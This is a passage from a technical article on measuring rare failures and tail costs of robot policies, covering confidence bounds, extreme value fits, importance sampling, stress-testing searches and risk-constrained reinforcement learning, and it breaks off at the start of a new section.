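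The intervals also assume that someone recorded each outcome correctly. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran 1,340 trials in which a low-cost robot arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket, and checked the operator's scores against recordings. The scores and recordings disagreed in 27 trials, or 2.0%. A disagreement rate of that size hardly matters for a success rate near 50%, but it is as large as B's time-out rate.

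### Bounds on the whole distribution and on CVaR

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all costs at once. For every cost *x*, it compares the share of recorded trials that cost at most *x* with the true share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is nowhere lower than the recorded one by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 200 trials and 95% confidence, ε is 8.7 percentage points. So up to 8.7% of future trials could be worse than anything on record. (The maximum alone gave 1.5%. DKW is weaker here because it allows the same error at every cost, although the recorded shares are much more accurate at the extremes.)

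An upper bound on a mean or a CVaR also requires a known maximum cost. Without one, a policy could have a one in 10,000 chance of a trial that costs a million seconds. This would add 100 seconds to the mean, but 98% of tests with 200 trials would not include such a trial. For recorded docking times, the cap *K* is the time limit of 120 seconds.

The CVaR bound that Vincent and colleagues use assumes the worst distribution that DKW allows, in which a fraction ε of trials moves from the cheap end to the cap. If ε is smaller than the tail fraction α, then with probability at least 1 − δ

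$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} \le \frac{\varepsilon K + T(\alpha - \varepsilon)}{\alpha} ,$$

where *T*(*s*) is the total cost of the worst fraction *s* of recorded trials, divided by *n*. If ε is at least α, the whole tail could sit at the cap, so the bound is just *K*.

For the docking controllers, ε is 8.7%, which is larger than the α of 5%. From the 200 trials, the team can therefore conclude only that the CVaR of each controller is at most 120 seconds, which it knew before the trials began. The next table assumes that longer tests would show the same proportions and that each of B's slow dockings took 70 seconds.

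| Trials | ε | Bound on A's CVaR | Bound on B's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7% | 120 s | 120 s |
| 600 | 5.0% | 120 s | 120 s |
| 2,400 | 2.5% | 74 s | 115 s |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 51 s | 102 s |
| CVaR in the recorded trials | | 28 s | 90 s |

The data begin to affect the tail estimate at about 600 trials, when ε drops to 5%. B needs about 1,700 trials because 2% of its recorded trials are already at the cap.

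A more direct argument works better for A. With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of A's trials take longer than 30 seconds, the longest observed. Even if all of those took 120 seconds and the rest of the worst 5% took 30, the CVaR would be 57 seconds. For B, the same argument gives a bound of 120 seconds, because its longest observed trial reached the cap. Here too, the team must choose the method in advance.

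Vincent and colleagues used an exact and slightly tighter version of DKW to bound the whole distribution of a policy's scores. They took five learned policies for simulated manipulation tasks, changed some colours in each scene, and calculated 100 bounds per task, each from 40 trials. The bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, against a target of 95%. Uncorrected estimates from the same trials were too optimistic about half the time. However, a bound from 40 trials allows about 19% of trials to have the worst possible score, so it is informative about typical performance but gives almost no information about rare disasters.

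### Choosing among policies and using a simulator

A team that tests several policies and keeps the one with the best bound is partly choosing the policy that had lucky trials. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, each tested on fresh trials. The lowest of the 100 bounds comes from an unusually lucky set of trials, so it is probably too low.

If each of *m* bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the lowest may hold with a probability of only (1 − δ)^*m*. For ten policies at 95%, that is 60%. To restore the overall confidence, each bound has to use the stricter error rate

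$$\bar\delta = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m} .$$

For ten policies this is 0.5%, which raises the number of trials needed to bound each policy's 99th percentile from 299 to 525. In a test with a simulated robot hand, Vincent and colleagues chose among 20 plans for turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They wanted a bound that held 80% of the time, and only the corrected bound did. The same problem arises when a team saves 20 versions of one policy during training and keeps the best. It is often simpler to choose a policy with one set of trials and then test only that policy on fresh ones.

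Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but their results describe the simulator rather than real trials. Vincent and colleagues measure the gap by a number *g*, the largest amount by which the simulator overstates the share of trials below any given cost. To bound a real quantile at level *p*, they bound the simulated quantile at *p* + *g*. A bound on the time-out rate rises by *g*, and in the CVaR bound ε becomes ε + *g*.

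These corrections soon become severe in the tail. If *g* is half a percentage point, bounding the 99th percentile takes 598 simulated trials instead of 299. If *g* is a full point, no number of simulated trials can bound that percentile. Vincent and colleagues admit that choosing *g* may be hard. By the DKW inequality, estimating the real distribution to within one percentage point everywhere takes about 15,000 real trials, and a team that had run that many would have little need for the simulator.

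*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) seeks intervals that are valid for any number of real trials, but for the mean of a score between 0 and 1. For rare time-outs, simulation is more useful for finding bad cases than for certifying their frequency. (Importance sampling, which makes bad cases more common and then corrects for it, comes up under "Searching for the costly trials that random testing misses".)

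### Why means converge slowly

If costs have a finite variance, the error of a sample mean shrinks like 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Under a power-law tail with an index *a* between 1 and 2, progress is slower. The largest of *n* costs grows roughly like *n*^(1/*a*), and this one trial adds about *n*^(1/*a*)/*n* to the mean. The error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it multiplies the number of trials by

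$$2^{\,a/(a-1)} .$$

At a tail index of 1.5, halving the error in the mean takes eight times as many trials. At 1.2 it takes 64 times as many, and at 1.1 it takes 2,048 times as many. At an index of 1.5, about two in three large tests give a mean that is too low, because they contain fewer extreme trials than expected. The remaining third may give a mean that is much too high.

A cap on costs makes the variance finite, but the test may still need many trials. In the earlier example of an error that grows until the robot recovers, the index was 1.5 and the smallest cost was *c*₀. To get a standard error of 5% of the mean, the team needs about 290 trials if the cap is 10*c*₀, 1,500 if it is 100*c*₀, and 17,000 if it is 10,000*c*₀. A smaller test can miss the extreme trials, which makes both the mean and the measured spread too small and the interval deceptively narrow.

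Estimating a CVaR is even harder because it depends only on the worst trials. In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) point out that the usual estimate varies a lot when it averages only a few trials. They propose extrapolating from moderately bad trials instead, and report an improvement for some distributions.

### Extreme value extrapolation

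Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare large values. Its usual tool for tails is the peaks-over-threshold method, which relies on a limit theorem that *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for use in training policies. For a wide class of distributions, the amount *y* by which a cost exceeds a high threshold *u* approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

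$$P(C > u + y \mid C > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

The scale σ stretches the tail and the shape ξ determines its type. A positive ξ means a power law with tail index 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means costs cannot exceed *u* + σ/|ξ|.

The analyst picks a threshold, subtracts it from every cost above it, and fits ξ and σ to the differences. Suppose the team tests a new docking controller 2,000 times with a limit of 600 seconds, which is when the battery runs out. No trial reaches the limit, 100 trials take more than 40 seconds, and the fit above 40 seconds gives ξ = 0.5 and σ = 20. (These numbers are invented too.) The estimated chance of a dead battery is then

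$$0.05 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.5 \times 560}{20}\right)^{-2} = \frac{0.05}{225} ,$$

or about one in 4,500. The same fit gives a 99th percentile of 89 seconds and a CVaR at 0.01 of 179 seconds.

But 100 exceedances give only a rough estimate of ξ. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√100 = 0.15, so values from 0.2 to 0.8 are compatible with the data. With σ adjusted to match, the chance of a dead battery is about one in 120,000 if ξ is 0.2 and one in 1,300 if ξ is 0.8. Observing no failures in 2,000 trials bounds the rate at about one in 670 without any assumption about the tail. The extrapolation therefore lowers a cautious team's upper bound by only about a factor of two, and only if the model is right.

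*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a low threshold leaves more data for the fit, but that the Pareto approximation may not hold there. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) tries to correct the resulting bias. An analyst with one data set can choose a threshold from plots, but *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) notes that a training algorithm has to choose thresholds so often that the choice must be automatic.

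Three plots help in choosing the threshold and checking the fit. The mean excess plot shows, for each threshold, the average excess of the costs above it. Where the model fits, the plot should be a straight line that rises for a power law with ξ below 1, stays level for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded one. A second plot shows the fitted ξ for many thresholds, and a sensible threshold is one where the estimates level off. A quantile plot compares the observed excesses with those the fitted model predicts, and its last few points deserve the most attention.

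### When extrapolation misleads

A time limit bends the mean excess plot downward. For a power law with index 1.5, the mean excess is twice the threshold and keeps rising. If the experimenter records longer trials as ending at the limit, the mean excess starts to fall at four ninths of the limit (53 seconds for a 120-second limit). An analyst who fits only the part beyond the bend will get a negative ξ and conclude that the tail is bounded, when the bound comes only from the time limit. The fit should treat trials stopped at the limit as censored, as a survival curve does. A battery that dies at 600 seconds, however, puts a real bound on trial length.

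A tail that mixes several causes is harder to detect. Suppose that when a robot is slow to dock, it is usually because it needs several passes, but from one start in 1,000 it circles forever. A test of 200 trials will probably contain no such start. The slow dockings may fit a generalized Pareto distribution well, with no problem visible in any plot, yet contain no information about the circling.

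Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured this kind of error in a related method. The method gives each test input a risk score, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the tail probability for the highest scores, and extends the line to the larger number of inputs expected in deployment. If the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input, the line fits only the other kinds and the forecast is too low. For example, a failure triggered by one prompt in a hundred million would probably not appear in a million test prompts, but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion.

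Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They based the score on the probability that a language model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also trained an agent in a simulated grid with rare traps so that its worst results would be easier to forecast, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. This training changes the policy rather than the statistical method, and it helps only if it includes the rare cases.

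The causes of failure were visible in Cowling's trials with the robot arm. In 282 of the 877 failures, the arm never started moving. In another nine, the gripper was still holding the ball when the 30 seconds ran out. With more time, most of the nine would probably have succeeded, but hardly any of the 282 would have, so a single curve fitted to the unfinished trials would describe neither group. Sorting trials by cause before fitting helps if each group is large enough.

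Extreme values also cluster within a trial. A robot that drifts too close to a wall usually stays there for several steps, so those steps are not independent. *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances* (2026) corrected for this dependence in a planner for a simulated wheeled robot. Constraint violations fell only from 3.0% to 2.7%, but the deepest violation shrank from 0.42 to 0.30 metres. For questions about whole trials, the simplest solution is to use one number per trial, such as its total cost.

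Extrapolation can also start from events less severe than the failure itself. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes extrapolating from near misses in ordinary driving to estimate the probability of collisions. Near misses are far more common than collisions, so there is much more data. The method works to the extent that collisions are near misses that went slightly further, but a car that fails to detect a lorry at all may have no near misses before it hits one.

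### Comparing two policies as the trials come in

With expensive robot trials, it is tempting to check the results after each one and stop when the difference looks convincing. An ordinary significance test does not allow this, since each extra look is another chance of a false alarm. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test called N-SCORE that does. Each policy's trial gets a score *r* between 0 and 1, and the running evidence *X* that the new policy is better starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

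$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \lambda\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)\,X_n .$$

This works like a bet on the new policy, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current stake at risk. The algorithm sets λ using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20 and keep the rate of false alarms at or below 5%.

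On five real-robot tasks, a fixed plan would have taken 500 trials. N-SCORE with partial credit for unfinished tasks took 286, while the best test that used only success or failure took 376. An older general-purpose method took 260 with the same partial credit, so most of the reduction came from early stopping and finer scores. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on some noisier comparisons, such as one between two policies that balance a simulated pendulum, where it needed 267 trials of each policy and the older method needed 677.

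N-SCORE compares means. If the docking team scored each trial as 1 minus its time divided by 120, B would average 0.87 and A 0.83, and B would probably win a long enough test. To compare time-outs instead, the team could score 1 for docking within the limit and 0 otherwise, and treat A as the new policy. Early stopping would then save few trials because time-outs are rare. Pairs in which both policies dock leave the evidence unchanged, and each time-out by B at most doubles it. Four time-outs would bring the evidence to at most 16, which is too little to decide the comparison within the 200 trials. Reaching 16 also requires λ to be 1, and with that setting a single pair in which only A timed out would reduce the evidence to zero.

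Another approach is to calculate an interval for each policy and see whether the two overlap. Vincent and colleagues did this for two robot policies on three kinds of task, using 97.5% confidence for each bound to get 95% for the pair. The intervals never overlapped. This approach usually takes more trials than a direct comparison, but it also shows whether the better policy is good enough.

### Variation between training runs

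Running more trials of one policy does not show how another policy trained the same way will behave, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained policies with eight methods on eight simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final mean reward and cost. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, it was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the three happened to agree, and researchers with only those three runs could not have told this from the interval.

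Cowling found the same problem on a real arm. With 100 demonstrations, one kind of policy succeeded in 6 of 30 trials across two training runs. One run failed all 20 of its trials, so the other must have succeeded in 6 of 10, and the combined rate of 20% describes neither run. By contrast, when Cowling tested the same policy twice on ten placements of the balls, the number of successes differed by two on average. Chance alone would give a difference of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time, so a gap that small between two training runs is very weak evidence that one is better.

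The formulas for trials also apply to runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives an interval of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that a new run succeeds after 50 successes in 50 runs, so up to about 7% of new runs could still fail. In the earlier invented cart example, training produced an unstable policy once in about 160 runs. A team would need about 480 runs without an unstable policy to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that.

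Few teams can do 480 training runs. A team that deploys exactly the policy it tested does not need them, because its trials already measure that policy's performance. If it retrains the policy every month, it should repeat the trials after each retraining.

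## Searching for the costly trials that random testing misses

Testing a policy that seldom fails takes many random trials. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the navigation tests, studied a simulated four-legged robot in *Self-Evolving Learning for Embodied AI with Criticality Model*. The robot failed in about 0.036% of its trials. At that rate, finding one failure takes about 2,800 random trials on average, and finding a hundred takes about 280,000. (An early version of the paper mistakenly gives 280,000 for a single failure.) Even with a hundred failures, the standard error is 10% of the estimated failure rate.

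Testers can get more failures from the same number of trials by making difficult conditions more common. Importance sampling does this and still yields a failure rate. Most other search methods find bad trials but do not show how often they would occur.

### Importance sampling

Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of a condition *s*, such as a start position, in ordinary use. The tester draws conditions from a different distribution *q*(*s*), called the proposal, which favours the difficult ones. Each trial then gets a weight that undoes the favouring, and the estimated failure rate is

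$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)},$$

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester picks a condition 75 times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure there counts as 1/75 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal never rules out a condition that can lead to failure.

An ideal proposal would contain only failures, but the tester does not know in advance where they are. In practice, a model predicts a risk score κ(*s*) from earlier trials, and the tester mixes in a share ε of ordinary sampling in case the model is wrong:

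$$q(s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\kappa(s)}{\sum_{s'}\kappa(s')} + \varepsilon\,P(s).$$

Because *q* is never less than ε*P*, no weight can exceed 1/ε.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the docking team has improved Controller B until it rarely times out. The floor has 1,000 equally likely start squares. The robot times out in 3% of trials that start from 12 squares beside a pillar and never times out from the rest, so the true time-out rate is 0.012 × 0.03 = 0.00036. A risk model has identified the 12 squares, and the team draws 90% of its starts from them and 10% from the whole floor.

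| | Pillar squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Share of starts in ordinary use | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Share of starts in the test | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Weight of each trial | 0.0133 | 10 |
| Time-outs expected in 10,000 trials | 270 | 0 |

The estimated time-out rate is 270 × 0.0133/10,000, or 0.00036, with a standard error of 6% of the rate. Random testing with 10,000 trials would have produced three or four time-outs and a standard error of 53%. It would need about 770,000 trials to bring the error down to 6%.

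### What the quadruped study gained

In the tests by He, Tian and colleagues, the robot had to reach a destination within 40 steps. At each step, the simulator placed a bump or dip of up to 10 centimetres near the robot, choosing among 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. Falls, hard knocks to the body or thighs, getting stuck and running out of time counted as failures. A small neural network scored every combination for risk at each step, and the simulator drew one from the mixture with ε = 0.01. A trial's weight was the product of the weights from all its steps.

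About 120,000 weighted trials produced at least 681 failures of the original policy, whereas random sampling would have produced about 43. The researchers then retrained the policy on data collected in the same way. The estimated failure rate fell from 0.000358 to 0.000305 after one round and to 0.000243 after six. It fell to 0.000147 when the retrained policy also took over from the original one at a lower level of predicted risk. Retraining on randomly collected data did not help. In 120,000 random trials, the first round's improvement would have reduced failures from about 43 to about 37, too small a difference to detect.

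All these rates assume that every bump is equally likely. The weights correct for the proposal but not for a wrong assumption about ordinary use, so the rates do not predict how often the robot would fail on real floors.

The researchers proved that the estimate is right on average and calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the recorded trials. They report no comparison with plain random trials for this robot. That comparison was feasible, since a standard error of 10% would have taken about 280,000 trials, and the team ran eleven weighted tests of about 120,000 trials each.

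### Missed failure regions

An estimate that is proven right on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose the docking robot also times out in 20% of trials from two squares beside a glass door, which the risk model rates as safe. The true time-out rate is then 0.00076. In 10,000 weighted trials, the robot starts from these squares about twice, so two tests in three contain no time-out there. In those tests, the team reports a rate of about 0.00036, less than half the true rate, with a narrow interval. In most of the remaining tests, one time-out with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to 0.00136, almost twice the true rate.

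Bootstrapping cannot reveal the problem in the first case, because resampling never produces a kind of failure that is absent from the data. The second case shows up as a single failure that makes up most of the estimate. It is better to run more trials near that failure's start than to discard it as an outlier. It also helps to check how the risk model scored the failures found in the ordinary share of the sampling. If it gave them low scores, it is probably missing others. Without that share, the team would never try the door squares, however many trials it ran.

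A risk model can also go out of date. The retrained quadruped system failed in 335 trials where the original policy had succeeded. A model fitted only to the old policy's failures might not direct testing towards these new ones, so the model needs fresh data after each retraining.

### Exploding weights

The mixture limits the weight of a single draw to 1/ε, which is 100 for the quadruped. But the weight of a trial with 40 draws is the product of 40 such weights, so its limit is 100⁴⁰, which is too large to be useful.

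Even modest weights can cause trouble. Suppose each step's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average is 1, as it should be, but after 40 steps a typical trial has a weight of about 0.003 and a few trials have enormous ones. The effective sample size measures this unevenness:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If we replace the two sums with their expected values, 120,000 such trials are equivalent to only about 16 equally weighted ones. With step weights of 0.9 and 1.1, they are equivalent to about 81,000. A failure-rate estimate depends most on the weights of the failed trials, so the team should also check how much the largest of those weights contributes. The estimate may also be unreliable if it jumps when one more trial is added.

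He, Tian and colleagues guarded against this in their simulated robot-arm tests by returning to ordinary sampling for the rest of a trial once its weight fell below 0.01. They also used importance sampling on a real arm that puts a banana on a plate. Those 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.4, so the researchers call one of their comparisons between retrained policies imprecise.

### Adaptive stress testing

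Importance sampling needs a risk model, and a model needs some failures to learn from. If a team has none, it can search for them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the surroundings instead of the robot. At each step it chooses a disturbance *x*, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The simulator reports how likely that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The learner is looking for the most likely path to failure, so its total reward is roughly

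$$R = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the trial ends in failure,} \\ \alpha + \beta f(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) explains that the constant α penalises trials without a failure and that the optional term β*f*(*s*) ranks those trials, for example by how close the car came to the pedestrian.

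Likelihood matters because almost any system fails under extreme enough conditions, such as when an oncoming car swerves at the last moment. If disturbances are independent and normally distributed, five gusts of one standard deviation each are about 22,000 times as likely as a single gust of five standard deviations with calm at the other four steps. The search therefore favors failures caused by several ordinary gusts, which are usually more useful to know about.

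Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and told the developers about the near-collisions it found. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than a tree search, with less computation.

The reward can also keep the search from finding useful failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that a learner rewarded for likely disturbances may choose only those and never reach a failure. Their alternative, based on an algorithm designed for problems with few rewards, found failures at a simulated pedestrian crossing without using the distance to the pedestrian to guide the search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso,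 Du and colleagues (2019) report that the original method tends to find unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a more varied set of failures.

Comparing two systems is another way to exclude unavoidable failures. Lee and colleagues describe a version that runs a new system and an old one in parallel and searches for disturbances that make only the new one fail. The docking team could search for starts from which B times out but A, the hand-written controller, docks. This would exclude starts from which the charger is blocked.

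None of these searches gives a failure rate. If 50 of 1,000 searched trials end in time-outs, the 5% reflects how strongly the search steered toward failures. The probability of the most likely failure path may also be far below the failure rate, because thousands of slightly less likely paths may add up to much more. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since a different search might have found some. But the failures found can be used to train the risk model for importance sampling, which does estimate a failure rate.

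### Searching for duration or cost

A search that only records whether a trial timed out treats a robot that docks in 119 seconds the same as one that docks in 12. Its results can't guide it towards a first time-out, or from there to worse trials. The simplest change is to maximise the trial's duration or cost, with a time limit well above the one used in service. For time-outs, the longest period without progress towards the charger is often a better target, because it also separates stuck robots from slow ones.

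*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) shows why severity matters. Its tests also used a quadruped robot, and a trial counted as a failure if the robot's average error in following a commanded velocity exceeded 0.7. An older search method, BAMS, concentrated on cases near that threshold and often missed the severe ones. The new method spread its trials over levels of severity and found more failures across them. It also predicted failures at four thresholds from 0.7 to 1.0 with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for BAMS. However, each search had only 30 trials, and the researchers ran each method with two random seeds.

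Importance sampling works for costs too. Replacing *f* with the trial cost *C* gives the mean, and putting the weights into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \approx \min_u\left\{u + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \max(C_i-u,\,0)\right\}.$$

The proposal should then favour conditions with a high expected excess cost, rather than those merely likely to cross a threshold. Otherwise a few very high-cost trials with large weights will dominate the result.

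### Imagined failures in learned video simulators

Some simulators are learned. A video world model, for example, is a neural network that takes recent camera images and a planned sequence of actions and generates a video of what might happen next. It starts from random noise, so different noise gives different futures for the same actions, most of them uneventful.

*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for noise that produces a video of a bad future. The user describes an event in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A second network, which processes both images and text, scores whether the video shows the event, and the algorithm adjusts the noise in small steps to raise that score. Another term in the objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. In tests on 100 failed attempts at six robot-arm tasks, the share of failures that the imagined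 videos reproduced rose from 54% to 94%.

A simulator that produced a spill every time would score 100%, so false alarms matter as much as the score. The method also simulated failures for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these were risky attempts that happened to go well, which is plausible but hard to verify. A toy car gave a cleaner test because the researchers knew exactly which failures were possible. The method found most of them and raised few false alarms, but it simulated many impossible failures without the term that keeps the noise ordinary.

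Besides avoiding unlikely noise, that term removes disturbances wherever the failure does not need them. The most likely path in adaptive stress testing can therefore be misleading, because it may look quite unlike a typical failed trial. Similarly, the single most probable combination of hundreds of thousands of random numbers is all zeros, yet a random draw practically never looks like that.

"Plausible" here means plausible according to the video model. When the researchers prompted a driving model that had not been trained on collisions to generate one, the other car vanished instead. An artefact like this hides a failure, because a team that counted only crashes would record a safe drive. The team can detect it by watching the videos or by testing whether the model reproduces known accidents.

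Conventional simulators can produce the opposite artefact, such as a robot that falls because its foot has sunk into the floor. If the failure disappears with a shorter simulation step or in a different physics program, the simulator probably caused it. A failure can also obey the simulator's physics but be unrealistic, for instance if every sensor errs in the worst direction at once. Such cases can be identified because their recorded disturbances are far less likely than those in ordinary trials. The best check is to repeat a milder version of the trial on the real robot, where that is safe.

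### Betting on simulators

Real trials can correct a simulator's errors, but they are scarce. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) uses simulators to decide how much each real trial should count. Before each trial, a bank of simulators predicts the robot's score, and the algorithm bets that the score will be above or below the current estimate. The bet is larger when the prediction is far from the estimate and the simulated scores vary little. After the trial, the algorithm relies more on the simulators that predicted well. The new estimate is the average of the real scores, weighted by the bets.

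Suppose the estimate is 0.3 and the simulators predict 0.4 with a variance of 0.2. The algorithm then bets (0.4 − 0.3)/0.2 = 0.5. If the robot scores 0.5, which is 0.2 above the estimate, the bet was in the right direction and the algorithm's imaginary wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. As with N-SCORE, the betting test for comparing two policies, wealth is unlikely to grow much by luck alone, so growth is evidence that the simulators help, though it does not guarantee a more accurate estimate.

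Chen and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved a bucket to a target. Most simulator banks gave more accurate estimates of the placement error than a plain average did, especially in later trials, even though the "simulators" were probability distributions unrelated to the robot. A deliberately biased bank did not help. The 90 test sequences are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were overlapping stretches of 30 trials from a single series of 119, which also supplied the true error used for comparison.

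The method estimates a mean and assumes independent trials. It cannot replace a search when failures are rare. At the quadruped's failure rate, 30 real trials have a 99% chance of all succeeding, and reweighting those successes cannot reveal a failure.

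## Training a policy to reduce its worst costs

Once the docking team knows which starts lead to time-outs, it can train the policy more on those starts. If that is not enough, the team can change the training objective so that very high-cost trials count for more than they would in a plain average. Methods that do this have reduced the highest costs on some simulated tasks. On others, they have mostly produced policies that stop doing the task and still have very high-cost trials.

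### A budget for the mean cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores for each trial, the trial cost *C* and the return *R*, which is the total reward for doing the task. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d .$$

Many algorithms turn the budget into an adjustable penalty. They maximise E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*), where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost of the latest trials is above *d* and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average is below *d*. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, though Tetteh and Fleming point out that with neural networks this method does not guarantee a policy within the budget.

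The multiplier λ depends only on the mean. Suppose the docking team sets a budget of 20 seconds. Controller B, the learned policy in the invented example, averages 15.9 seconds, so λ falls to zero. The same would happen with a policy that docks in exactly 15.9 seconds every time. If the budget were 15 seconds, both policies would average 0.9 seconds over it, and λ would rise equally.

A positive λ penalizes B's time-outs somewhat, because they add to the mean. But turning one time-out into an ordinary 12-second docking saves 108 seconds, which lowers the mean only as much as cutting 0.54 seconds from each of the 200 trials. If the small savings are easier to learn, training will probably produce those first.

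### Predicting the distribution of cost

Algorithms of this kind often use a critic, a network that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given state. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean cost. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes WCSAC, an algorithm whose critic predicts the whole distribution of costs. WCSAC calculates the CVaR from that distribution and raises the multiplier when the CVaR, rather than the mean, is over budget.

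The simpler version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, so it needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \mu + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma .$$

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the worst 5% of trials, the formula multiplies σ by about 2.06. If B's ordinary dockings all took 12 seconds and its slow ones 70, its standard deviation would be 17.9 seconds and the formula would give a CVaR of 53 seconds instead of the correct 90.

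The other version does not assume that costs are normally distributed. Its critic takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the cost at that quantile. Averaging these costs over the top fractions gives the CVaR. In a toy problem where costs fell into two separate clusters, this version stayed within its budget at every risk level that Yang and colleagues tried. The version that assumes a normal distribution went over budget when they set it to control the worst 10%.

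They also trained simulated robots to reach a goal (PointGoal) or press a button (CarButton) while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25 for the worst half of trials.

| Training method | PointGoal return | PointGoal cost, worst half | CarButton return | CarButton cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 28.9 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 247.1 |
| Constraint on the mean | 23.1 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 80.9 |
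| CVaR, normal critic | 19.5 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 63.0 |
| CVaR, quantile critic | 9.2 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 20.1 |

Only the policies trained with the quantile critic met the budget on both tasks, but they earned about a third of the unconstrained return on PointGoal and almost none on CarButton. With the normal critic, the multiplier soon settled at a low value while the policy was still over budget, apparently because the critic underestimated the cost. The tail was defined mildly, as the worst half of trials, so these results provide little evidence about the worst 1%.

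### Remaining budget as part of the state

A policy that observes only its surroundings acts the same whether it has used none of its budget or nearly all of it. But the best policy for CVaR generally depends on what has already happened in the trial (*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, 2026).

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget *z* to what the policy observes. It starts at *d* and falls by the cost of each step, if later costs count as much as early ones. Once *z* is negative, a fixed penalty *n* replaces the usual score at every step. An infinite penalty would require every trial, not just the average one, to stay within the budget. Training needs a finite penalty, but Sootla and colleagues prove that as *n* grows, the best achievable score approaches the best score under an infinite penalty. The method changes only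 the simulated environment, so it works with any standard algorithm. A policy trained on one budget can also adapt to others.

Sauté RL helps less once a trial goes over budget. Every action then receives the same penalty, so training doesn't teach the policy to keep a cost of 30 from growing to 300. If the cost is time, as in docking, the remaining budget is the time left. The robot might then take more risks near the deadline, as the simulated car in a queue did in work by Pardo and colleagues.

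### A limit on the probability of going over budget

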